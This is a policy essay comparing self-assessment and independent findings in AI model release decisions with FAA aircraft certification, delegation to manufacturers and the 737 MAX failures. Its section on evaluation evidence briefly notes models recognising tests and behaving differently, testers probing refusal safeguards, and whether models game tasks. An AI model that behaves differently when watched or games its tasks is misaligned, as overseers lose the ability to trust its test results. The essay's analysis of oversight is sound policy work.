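# Developer Self-Assessment and Independent Findings in the Approval of AI Models

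## What it means to approve an AI model, and who decides now

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new AI models several times a year. Before each release, the developer tests the model, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and decides whether to go ahead. Regulatory approval adds a step in which someone acting for the public examines the developer's evidence and decides whether to believe it. No regulator in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union does this for general-purpose AI models today. A regulator that wanted to would struggle to find staff, because most of the people able to judge the evidence work for the companies that produce it. Aviation regulators have faced a similar problem for decades and have precise terms for it.

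### Showing and finding

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Under *49 U.S.C. § 44704*, the head of the agency issues the certificate on finding that the aircraft is properly designed and meets the agency's regulations and minimum standards. Before that, under the federal regulation *Compliance with applicable requirements*, the manufacturer must show that the design complies with every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it has shown this, and sign a statement that it has complied. The manufacturer's evidence is called the *showing of compliance*, and the official judgement that this evidence is sufficient is called the *finding of compliance*.

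Cabin evacuation is a simple example. *Emergency evacuation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the maker of an aircraft with more than 44 passenger seats to show that a full load of passengers and crew can reach the ground within 90 seconds in simulated emergency conditions, normally by an actual demonstration. The limit is the same whoever times the test. The manufacturer runs the evacuation and reports the time as its showing of compliance. The FAA does more than read that report before making its finding. Under *Order 8110.4C* (2005), the agency's internal manual on type certification, engineers approve the test plan in advance, including a step-by-step procedure and pass/fail criteria, inspectors check that the article under test matches the drawings, and a witness signs a record that the testers followed the plan.

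The manual also distinguishes test data from the argument a manufacturer builds on them. If a helicopter maker reuses a certified part in a new design, the old data remain valid, but the maker must show compliance again, because data that proved the old claim may not prove the new one. The same applies to AI developers who use tests of an earlier model to argue for its successor. In its advisory circular *AC 21-51*, the FAA reminds applicants that they remain responsible for showing compliance even when the agency or its representatives have made the finding.

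This leaves open who makes the finding. The FAA delegates many of its findings to people employed by manufacturers, and it authorises some companies, including Boeing, to select those people. For an AI model, the three candidates are the developer's own staff, a private assessor, and government testers such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

When an AI company's safety team concludes today that a model is fit for release, its conclusion is part of the company's own showing. It is not a delegated finding, because no regulator has delegated anything. The FAA (2017) described a similar arrangement as a goal for aviation in a guide written with industry associations. It reported that it or its designees took part in nearly 100 percent of individual compliance activities. Under the goal, called "Applicant Showing Only", it would accept a manufacturer's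 data with no review by anyone, but only after judging the manufacturer competent. AI developers already release models on the basis of their showing alone, though no agency has judged them competent.

### What the evidence consists of

To evaluate a model, testers usually give it a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses. What they are looking for varies.

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model can do in fields such as hacking or biology if someone asks it to. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to draw out the ability. Tests of behaviour look for things the model does without anyone wanting it to, such as lying or taking actions outside its task. These results can mislead because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an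 AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warning that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

Safeguard tests apply when a model has a dangerous ability and the developer has tried to block its misuse, for instance by training the model to refuse certain requests from the public. Testers try to get past the block to see how much effort it takes.

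A finder would also want to review the company itself. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that isolated tests of a model can mislead, because risk also depends on how a company secures its systems and makes safety decisions, and because a model can do harm inside the company without being released to the public. They want auditors to interview staff and to see governance records, training processes and how the company allocates its computing power.

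This material appears in two kinds of document. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which capability levels trigger which safeguards. A *system card* is the report released with a model that describes its tests and their results. The framework roughly corresponds to an aviation regulation and the card to a manufacturer's compliance report, but the comparison is loose. The FAA expects a compliance report to proceed logically from the requirement to the claim, with enough evidence to establish the "overwhelming likelihood" that the claim is true, whereas a system card, as NPR notes, can give little detail on how the developer reached its results.

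### Who decides in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, the decision to release a general-purpose model rests in practice with its developer in all three jurisdictions. (Products that contain AI, such as medical devices, may need approval under the rules of their own sector.)

United States policy explicitly leaves release decisions to developers. President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in June. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that nothing in the order authorises a mandatory licence, pre-clearance or permit for releasing a model. Developers may volunteer models for a government assessment of their hacking ability, and are then asked to give the government access to the most capable ones for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Mondaq's *White House Issues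 Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the scheme as falling short of mandatory approval but says it appears intended to bring about a similar result by voluntary means. State laws, including California's, require large developers to publish their safety frameworks but leave the release decision to them.

On 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. The accord is voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it to mean that the country would stick to self-regulation. Officials and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and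 to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start a month before the standards have to exist, and the companies will set those standards themselves.

The EU's AI Act is stricter. It requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce their risks, and the European Commission can demand changes afterwards. But no EU body has to approve a model before release, and the Act recommends but does not require third-party evaluation, as NPR reported in September. The United Kingdom has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute tests models that developers agree to share.

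Developers use this freedom to delay models as well as to release them. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to do safety and security work, although this set it back against competitors. It added that it was making "consequential safety decisions" without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the start of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks. He will extend the delay if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, but nobody outside the company has to be satisfied before training starts. Amodei apparently thinks there should be an outside check. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*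 quotes his essay's call for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license.

### Finding against what?

An FAA engineer judging an evacuation test compares the result with a requirement the government wrote. If a legislature appointed someone to judge AI models, that person would find that most AI safety requirements are thresholds developers wrote for themselves.

In an invented but typical case, a developer promises stronger safeguards once its model could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The model then answers 60 percent of a set of expert virology questions correctly. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether that shows substantial help, and neither could point to a text that settles the matter. The developer can also rewrite the threshold if it becomes inconvenient. An aircraft manufacturer that wants relief from a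 safety rule has to petition the FAA for an exemption, go through public comment, and argue that the exemption would benefit the public without harming safety.

Methods for testing AI models are also immature. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results get noisier as testing moves from single models to systems of several agents. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss of control over AI, said it is very hard to get results that are informative outside the test settings. The tests still have some value. Mallen also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals, and evaluators regard test results as among the best evidence the industry has.

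Aircraft certification also depends on judgment. Certification flight tests rely partly on a pilot's opinion. The FAA keeps no list of approved methods of analysis and leaves the manufacturer to show that its data are valid. Besides checking each rule, the FAA must make the open-ended finding that the design has no unsafe features. Where the existing rules do not fit a new design, the agency writes special conditions for it, or decides that other features make up for a rule the design cannot literally meet. The agency does this work itself, since rulemaking and decisions about equivalent safety always require its direct involvement. It also excludes new standards that are still "developing an experience base" from full delegation. Nearly every threshold in AI safety would fall under that exception.

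Brundage and colleagues divide an audit into two jobs: verifying what the company claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. An independent judge of an AI model could do at least part of the first job today. With enough access, the judge can check the developer's honesty (whether it ran the tests it describes, and whether it softened or withheld bad results) and its rigour (whether the tests were good enough to support the conclusion). For the second job, Brundage and colleagues list three standards: the company's own stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Because there is little regulation and no settled best practice, the judge is mostly left with the company's own policies. Finding that a developer kept its promises is useful, but it does not show whether the promises were adequate. The judge cannot establish compliance in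 the FAA's sense until somebody other than the developer writes the requirement.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust, not how safe the model is. The scale therefore does not fill the gap, and they do not intend it to. They place the best current practice at level 1 and regard levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out material deception by the company.

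OpenAI has proposed something like a shared standard. It would set capability thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations, and would let a developer past the first threshold only if people could still monitor the model adequately. Laboratories could in principle compare perplexity scores, which would help determine who has to take the test, as the 44-seat threshold does in the evacuation rule. But OpenAI gives no pass mark for monitorability, which would be the counterpart of the rule's 90-second limit. It concedes that applying such standards will always take some judgement.

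The US government's benchmark under the June order likewise determines only which models the government can see early. The benchmark is classified, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and judges models against it.

### What "independent" can mean

The White House accord, like most proposals for outside judges, calls for independent ones, but "independent" can mean several things. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, by a committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's flight software for NASA in the early 1990s, distinguishes these meanings, and its scheme also applies well to AI models.

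Independence from a company's *money* means that the company does not control the assessor's budget, so it cannot underfund the work or use funds as pressure. This independence comes in degrees. According to NPR, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said in one report that it takes no payment from AI companies, apart from access to their products without paying for all the computing power. It acknowledged that this benefit, along with its work on unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

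Independence from a company's *management* means that the assessor answers to someone outside the company and decides for itself what to examine, how and when to examine it, and which problems to pursue. The National Academies committee also wanted such an assessor to report simultaneously to the developers and the managers above them. AI evaluators mostly lack this kind of independence. Brundage and colleagues observe that when an assessment uses non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, its scope and what the assessor publishes.

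The committee used the term technical independence for independence from a company's *data and methods*. The assessor uses people who did not build the system, forms its own view of the problem and runs its own tests. If it must share tools with the developer, it should check those tools separately, so that a fault in them does not hide a fault in the product. An assessor that reruns the developer's tests on the developer's setup can confirm the reported score and still miss flaws the tests do not cover.

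An assessor can have close access to a developer without being independent of it. In September Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with access like an employee's, which puts them in a strong position to see the company's data. But Accenture also has a separate business arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies, and NPR found that the press releases did not address the possible conflict.

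The National Academies committee used "embedded" to mean a team that was on the developer's payroll and reported to the same level of management as the people whose work it checked. The committee thought such a team was barely independent, because it risked approving the group's mistakes without noticing them. Accenture's evaluators have a different employer, so they are not in quite that position, but they will share the developer's workplace and much of its information. One reason to accept some closeness is that, according to Air Force officials who spoke to the committee, the farther an assessor is from the daily work, the longer its findings take to reach the people who can act on them.

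## How aviation regulators delegate findings to manufacturers

The FAA depends on engineers employed by manufacturers to make most of its findings about the aircraft their own companies design, although the National Academies committee doubted that a team on a developer's payroll could check the developer's work independently.

Federal law (49 U.S.C. § 44702(d)) lets the head of the FAA delegate to a qualified private person, called a *designee*, the examinations, tests and inspections that lead to a certificate. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) states that, while making a finding, designees represent the agency, must follow its policies and are legally distinct from their employers. The FAA can withdraw the authority at any time and for any reason.

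### From application to certificate

A manufacturer begins by briefing the FAA on the planned aircraft and its unusual features. After the manufacturer formally applies, the FAA assigns a team and sets the *certification basis*, the list of rules and special conditions the design must meet. The manufacturer then writes a certification plan, which states how it will show compliance with each rule (by analysis, laboratory test, flight test or inspection) and whether an FAA employee or a designee should make the finding.

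The FAA makes the final decision on that split. It cannot delegate a few decisions, such as special conditions and exemptions, but it can keep or delegate most findings after considering how dangerous a mistake would be and how far it trusts the manufacturer's own checks. In principle it keeps whatever is novel or critical to safety and delegates the routine work. But the FAA learns what is novel mainly from the manufacturer, so a company that describes a new system as a small addition to an old one may end up assessing that system itself, as happened with the 737 MAX.

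Suppose the certification plan calls for a stress analysis of a new wing fitting. An engineer at the company writes the analysis, and a designee at the same company, whose authority covers structures, checks whether the loads are realistic, the material data are valid and the analysis shows compliance with the rule it cites. The designee can send the work back. Once satisfied, the designee signs a form stating that the data comply. Some designees are authorized only to recommend approval, and an FAA engineer then decides. Otherwise, the signature counts as the finding of compliance, and nobody at the FAA has to read the analysis.

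A designee should judge someone else's work, but this has not always happened. The Department of Transportation's inspector general confirmed in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, quoted by World of Aviation, that some Boeing engineers had worked on a design and then approved it on the FAA's behalf.

In flight testing, the manufacturer flies the aircraft first and reports the results, and the FAA's own pilots then fly it to verify them. Before they do, they need a Type Inspection Authorization, which records the agency's acceptance that the aircraft is safe to test and matches the design on paper. Mike Borfitz, a former FAA manager, notes in the Aviation Week opinion piece *Why FAA And Boeing Should Take New 777-9 Certification Path* that the agency has lost test pilots and engineers in such work. He describes a 2021 letter in which the FAA told Boeing that the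 777-9 was not ready for FAA flight testing, although the company's designees had apparently suggested that it was. The letter listed 11 problems, including an uncommanded pitching movement during a flight in December 2020.

Once the findings are complete, the manufacturer signs its statement of compliance, a final board confirms that every item in the plan is complete, and the FAA issues the type certificate.

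### From individual designees to the ODA

The FAA's predecessor set up its first designee programmes for aircraft engineering in the 1940s, when the industry was growing faster than the agency. Under that system, the manufacturer proposed an experienced employee, and the FAA decided whether to appoint them. An FAA engineer then advised the designee and reviewed their filings. Roberts, in *The FAA delegating safety assessments to Boeing is not new*, cites a former designee who started in the 1970s and remembers this as a "system that worked".

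In the 1950s the FAA's predecessor also began delegating to whole organisations, starting with makers of small aircraft, engines and propellers. Separate programmes for repair stations and airlines followed. The 2005 rule replaced these programmes with a single one, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in 2009. The company that receives the authorisation is the *ODA holder*. Within the company, an *ODA unit* of at least two people makes findings for the FAA under an administrator, who is also a company employee. According to the FAA's *Become an ODA*, a company applies by submitting the administrator's résumé, a list of proposed unit members with the limits of their authority, and a draft procedures manual.

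The table compares the older arrangement with the ODA as the FAA designed it.

| | Individual designee | ODA unit member |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The manufacturer nominates and the FAA appoints | The company selects; the FAA reviews its choices until it trusts the company to choose alone |
| Who supervises day to day | An FAA adviser | The company's ODA administrator |
| What the FAA checks | The designee's own work | The company's procedures and a sample of the unit's work |
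| Who talks to the FAA | The designee | Typically the administrator |
| Who pays | The manufacturer, or a client if the designee is a consultant | The company |

Manufacturers wanted the FAA to have no part in selecting unit members. During the rulemaking, Boeing and others objected that reviewing each proposed member contradicted the idea of supervising a system. The FAA replied that it would keep reviewing a company's choices until the company had proved it could pick qualified people, and that experienced companies might eventually need no review. It did not regard unit members as its own appointees. By late 2011, the Department of Transportation's inspector general had found that the ODA "significantly reduced" the FAA's role in approving individuals, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee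 on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The FAA argued that managing one organisation takes less effort than managing hundreds of individuals, so the change would give its engineers more time for the riskiest work. Fourteen of the 36 commenters opposed the proposal, including two unions that represent FAA staff. One commenter warned that supervising systems would mean less technical supervision. The FAA disagreed, saying the approach had already worked in its earlier programmes for organisations.

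The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a 2015 audit in which the inspector general found that the FAA's checks on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODAs) often turned up minor problems, such as paperwork errors, and had little to do with possible failures of critical systems. In 2017 three unions told the FAA that audits months or years after a finding were unlikely to catch an unsafe design. They also said that expecting a company under financial pressure to always make the right finding "contradicts human nature".

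The change in how unit members communicate with the FAA may matter as much as the change in who appoints them. Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*, a law firm's guide, explains that unit members answer to the FAA when they act for it, but their communications typically run through the unit's administrator. An engineer with a doubt about a design therefore usually reaches the agency through a colleague. The administrator is also in a difficult position, because the job is to uphold the FAA's requirements inside a company that wants its aircraft on time. The former designee Roberts cites said that in-house units had often been "quite aggressive in pushing back against the agency".

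The FAA has since taken back some of this control. According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook*, under the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025) the agency again approves unit members at companies that certify their own designs, assigns them FAA advisers, and allows them to contact it directly. The ODA system is still growing. NATA, a trade association for aviation businesses, says in *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025) that the new procedures will eventually reduce the number of individual designees in favour of ODAs.

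### Why the FAA delegates

The simplest reason regulators delegate findings is that they have too few staff. In 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. Boeing had about 1,500 unit members, more than 60 for every engineer in that office. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

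Taking delegated work back from manufacturers would be expensive. Negroni (2019), in *A Lesson For Boeing & the FAA*, reports that the FAA's acting head told Congress after the second 737 MAX crash that the agency would need another $1.8 billion and 10,000 more staff to do so. The branch that certifies aircraft had fewer than 1,400 people at the time. The FAA was defending its own system, so the estimate may be high, but even a tenth of those extra staff would enlarge the branch by more than two-thirds.

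Companies also benefit from delegation, since they pay their designees and get faster approvals in return. Their lobbying caused some of the growth in delegation. *Regulatory delegation at the FAA*, a blog post on reporting by the New York Times, describes how Boeing and two trade associations helped shape a 2018 law that pushed the FAA to delegate more and made it harder to take back delegated tasks. A former FAA lawyer told the newspaper that the law "mandated regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would come to control the agency that regulates it.

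### Judging people instead of machines

The sociologist John Downer thinks the FAA would have to delegate even with unlimited money. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer 2009), a discussion paper that became the journal article *Trust and technology* (2010), starts with a test that looks simple. To certify an engine, testers run it at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The rules say the birds must hit the engine where it is most vulnerable, so somebody has to decide where that is. For most modern engines it is the leading edge of the fan blade, but a heavier or faster bird can move the greatest stress to the blade's root. The bird's speed is also disputed. The FAA chose 200 knots, arguing that a faster bird can stress the blade less, but the airline pilots' union doubted this.

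Downer argues that every test rests on judgements like these, which no rulebook can settle. Making them well takes *tacit knowledge*, the kind people acquire by working closely with a technology and cannot fully write down. The engineers who design the aircraft have this knowledge, but FAA staff mostly lack it because they visit the work and do not do it. On this argument, the FAA has to rely on the manufacturer's engineers, whom the public has no reason to trust because they work for the manufacturer. The FAA can, however, judge the engineers. By dealing with them constantly, it learns who is careful, honest and respected by colleagues, and it vouches for them to the public. Downer calls this *second-order regulation*.

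An internal FAA review in 1989 concluded that the agency had to delegate practically all the certification of the flight management system on Boeing's 747-400 because its staff did not know the system well enough to contribute to the test requirements or verify compliance. FAA branches that handled advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75 to 95 percent of their test plans, while the branches for aircraft structures delegated the least. This is nearly the reverse of official policy, under which the FAA keeps novel work and delegates routine work. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees per FAA certification employee rose from about three to 11, and in some of the most complex specialties it passed 30.

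I find the argument persuasive about how the FAA works and less so about whether it has to work that way.

However, the 1989 figures do not show that the expertise was beyond the FAA's reach, because they could also mean that it failed to hire the right people. The agency set up a programme of in-house specialists and identified 23 fields in which it needed one, but by Downer's own account it had authorisation for 11 posts and had filled eight.

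Some people with the right knowledge do not work for the applicant. One engineer told Downer that the best judges of a person's competence in a specialty are that person's peers. Some of those peers work for rival manufacturers, consultancies and universities. They would know less about a particular aircraft, but most of them would have no stake in its schedule.

Downer takes the conflict of interest seriously, whereas official reviews have mostly dismissed it on the ground that crashes ruin manufacturers. After a run of accidents involving the DC-10 in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled their options to buy more, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete, because a company that has staked its future on a new design also fears delay, and because certification would be unnecessary if self-interest were enough to ensure safety.

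His account fits the older designee system better than the ODA. The FAA can vouch for people only if it knows them, and 24 engineers cannot know 1,500 unit members, especially when the company picked those members and they mostly speak to the agency through an administrator. Under the ODA, the FAA mainly judges how well the company judges its own people, which puts the agency one step further from the aircraft.

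### Other arrangements in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves the manufacturer itself as a *design organisation* instead of using designees for this work. A company needs this approval to obtain a type certificate for an airliner. To get it, the company must run an internal system that includes an independent check, in which an engineer who did not produce the compliance evidence verifies and signs it. These engineers do not act for EASA, so their signatures are part of the company's showing of compliance. The rule would exclude the Boeing engineers who approved their own designs, but it would allow a close colleague to do the check.

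EASA then decides how much of the evidence to examine itself. Under rules the EU adopted in 2019, it divides the certification programme into groups of related tests and analyses. For each group, it estimates how likely the company is to overlook a failure to comply, given how novel and complex the work is and how well the company has performed in that field. It also considers how badly such a failure would affect safety. Where both the likelihood and the safety effect are low, EASA accepts the company's declaration without looking at the evidence behind it. Where they are high, its experts review documents and witness tests. A regulator of AI models could use the same method, although it would have much less experience to base its estimates on.

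The European approach is explicit about trusting the company, since EASA does not treat a company's signature as the agency's own finding. But it shares a weakness with the American approach, because EASA still needs the company to tell it what is new. Congress favoured the European approach and in 2003 ordered the FAA to create a similar certificate for American design organisations.

Regulators can also delegate to a company that did not design the product. The 2005 rule made this easier by dropping the requirement that an organisation already hold an FAA certificate, which opened the ODA to consulting firms. The FAA still required the firm itself to have a record of working with the agency, so a new firm founded by experienced engineers would not qualify until it had built one.

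A company that wants to modify an existing aircraft can hire a third-party ODA, an authorised firm that reviews the design and issues a supplemental type certificate on the FAA's behalf. In Aviation Week, Borfitz proposed that Boeing also contract with an outside ODA, whose staff would work alongside the FAA's. He argued that such a firm's administrator could refuse a request without feeling threatened. Borfitz is an ODA administrator, so he has some stake in the idea. A reader objected that Boeing would still pay the firm, and compared the arrangement to credit rating agencies, whose customers can shop around for a better grade. The same risk exists when a company chooses an ODA to approve a modification, and locating the ODA away from Boeing's offices would not remove it.

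Before the federal government regulated aircraft, insurers arranged inspections. They paid for crashes, so they had a reason to want strict inspectors. In the early 1920s their association asked Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, to register pilots, write standards for manufacturers and certify finished aircraft. Underwriters Laboratories employed 33 inspectors between 1921 and 1925, led by a test pilot. According to an archivist whom Negroni interviewed, the work ended as people realised that aviation would cross borders and need public infrastructure, and began to ask the federal government to take over. By 1927 the government was using private persons to do part of the job. The episode shows that private certification for insurers was workable for the simple aircraft of the time, but it was too short to establish whether it made flying safer.

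### Delegation and the safety record

Flying became much safer while delegation grew. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, when the country had more than ten million commercial flights a year. These figures cover US carriers, so they exclude the 346 people who died on 737 MAXs flown by foreign airlines.

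Even a complete count would not establish that delegation caused the improvement. Of the 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991 for which Downer reports a known cause, 12.5 percent were due to a failure of the aircraft's design or systems and 71.7 percent to human error. Better training and procedures could therefore have produced much of the later gain, regardless of who made the findings. Woodlock, a sociologist of law, notes that some scholars see no direct link between regulation of any kind and aviation's safety record.

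Aviation's record shows that a very safe system can rely heavily on manufacturers' employees. After the 737 MAX crashes, a committee that reviewed the FAA's certification process for the Transportation Department concluded that delegation was not broken, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*. It is harder to say whether the same would hold in another industry. In a later paper, Downer argues that calculations of a new airframe's future reliability cannot work in principle, but do work in practice for reasons specific to aviation. He warns against taking that success as a reason to trust similar calculations for nuclear plants.

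## What went wrong on the 737 MAX and what was changed

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Investigators found several separate failures. Delegation was an obvious possible cause, since Boeing employees had made most of the official findings on the aircraft, but the FAA's own staff were responsible for some of the failures.

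### What MCAS did

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. For the MAX, Boeing fitted larger engines in a new position, which made the aircraft less stable in some manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically lowers the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the movable surface at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor on the fuselage showed a high angle of attack, meaning that the aircraft was meeting the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down in normal flight, and again after the pilots had corrected it.

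MCAS activated repeatedly on both flights. It pushed the Lion Air aircraft's nose down more than 20 times, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which investigated the MAX for 18 months. A different crew had encountered the same fault in that aircraft the day before. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told them to cut power to the stabiliser with two switches, and they landed safely, but the captain's log entry did not mention the switches. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS activated four times.

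Poor maintenance also contributed. The Lion Air sensor had come from a Florida repair shop whose certificate the FAA later revoked. But sensors fail, and certification is supposed to ensure that one faulty sensor cannot cause a crash.

### How MCAS got through certification

Boeing applied in January 2012 to amend its existing 737 certificate instead of seeking a new one. For an amended certificate, the FAA examines only what has changed and whatever the changes affect. Boeing listed 12 significant changes. According to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, MCAS was not listed separately but came under the eleventh, "System revisions". This committee, appointed by the Transportation Secretary, also found that delegation was not broken. Boeing's early briefings to the FAA contained 482 slides, with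 two lines on MCAS.

Staff at a June 2013 Boeing meeting worried, according to the minutes, that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". So they decided to call it MCAS inside the company and describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an older system on the 737. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed, and the House committee found no evidence that this person told the agency. Boeing's lawyer later wrote to the committee that the team had merely decided to keep the name MCAS. The committee noted that the letter left out the part of the record about what to tell outsiders.

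The description of MCAS as an extension of the speed trim system was convincing because speed trim had a good record, with about 200 million flight hours on the 737. The special committee still described MCAS this way after both crashes.

Training mattered to Boeing because it had agreed in a contract to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator before flying the new one. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

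The safety argument for MCAS relied on pilots to handle a malfunction. Boeing and the FAA both reasoned that a malfunction would look like a runaway stabiliser, an emergency for which pilots already had a checklist. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and judged the result "catastrophic". A single test with one pilot cannot establish how long a typical crew would need, but the result contradicted the assumption behind the safety argument and should have led Boeing to test more crews. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about it, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the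 agency. Boeing said it had not been required to share the documents.

MCAS was originally meant for tight turns at high speed. Boeing then found that the aircraft needed help with handling near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS much more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. One of them, the programme's chief project engineer, later told House staff he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to it.

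Within hours of that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to agree to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. After making MCAS more powerful, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Boeing also failed to submit certification documents on the change, according to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

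Courthouse News reports that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign but the engineers responsible for certification did not. The House committee similarly found that the FAA's test pilots in Seattle had taken part in tests that the redesign affected but did not tell the office that oversaw Boeing or the group that reviewed pilot training. Both learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash.

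*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), gave a further reason why nobody at the FAA saw the danger. The JATR, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as one complete function. An engineer could check one document, find nothing wrong, and still not learn what the software could do to the aircraft.

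### How much the FAA delegated

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans (32 percent) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87 percent). The House committee cites these figures from the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020).

Other accounts give different starting figures. The special committee reports that the FAA first delegated 35 of 93 plans, and the JATR put the initial share at about 40 percent. In all three accounts, the share then grew. The special committee describes this growth as normal for a large project and attributes it to the FAA becoming more comfortable with the design as testing went on.

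Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, then delegated the final approval to Boeing late in the process. According to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the plans delegated by the end of 2016 included those for flight controls and the stabiliser, which covered MCAS. The FAA's growing comfort was misplaced for this system because its certification engineers were relying on a description that Boeing had made obsolete in March.

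The JATR also noted that the FAA had authorized Boeing employees to accept many of the certification plans, in addition to making findings under them. This did not appear to be common practice, though the panel did not survey other manufacturers exhaustively. If the company's own staff accept a plan, the FAA loses its best early opportunity to ask for a different test.

### What Boeing's authorised employees knew

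Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA noticed the flaws that later caused the crashes. In December 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, one of these employees raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted the concerns. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation", and the concerns never reached the FAA.

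A separate fault affected a cockpit alert that was supposed to light up when the two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing told its software supplier that the alert did not work on most MAXs, because the software made it work only with an optional display. An authorised employee agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault without telling the FAA or the airlines. The alert was not classed as critical to safety, but it was part of the approved design, so these aircraft did not match their certificate.

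The House committee concedes that not all of these failures to report concerns broke FAA rules. The authorised employees had to decide whether the design complied with the regulations, but they had no specific duty to report safety concerns. Boeing's procedures also made informal reports difficult. According to the JATR, an authorised employee could contact the FAA's Boeing office directly only on technical matters, to understand a documented method of showing compliance.

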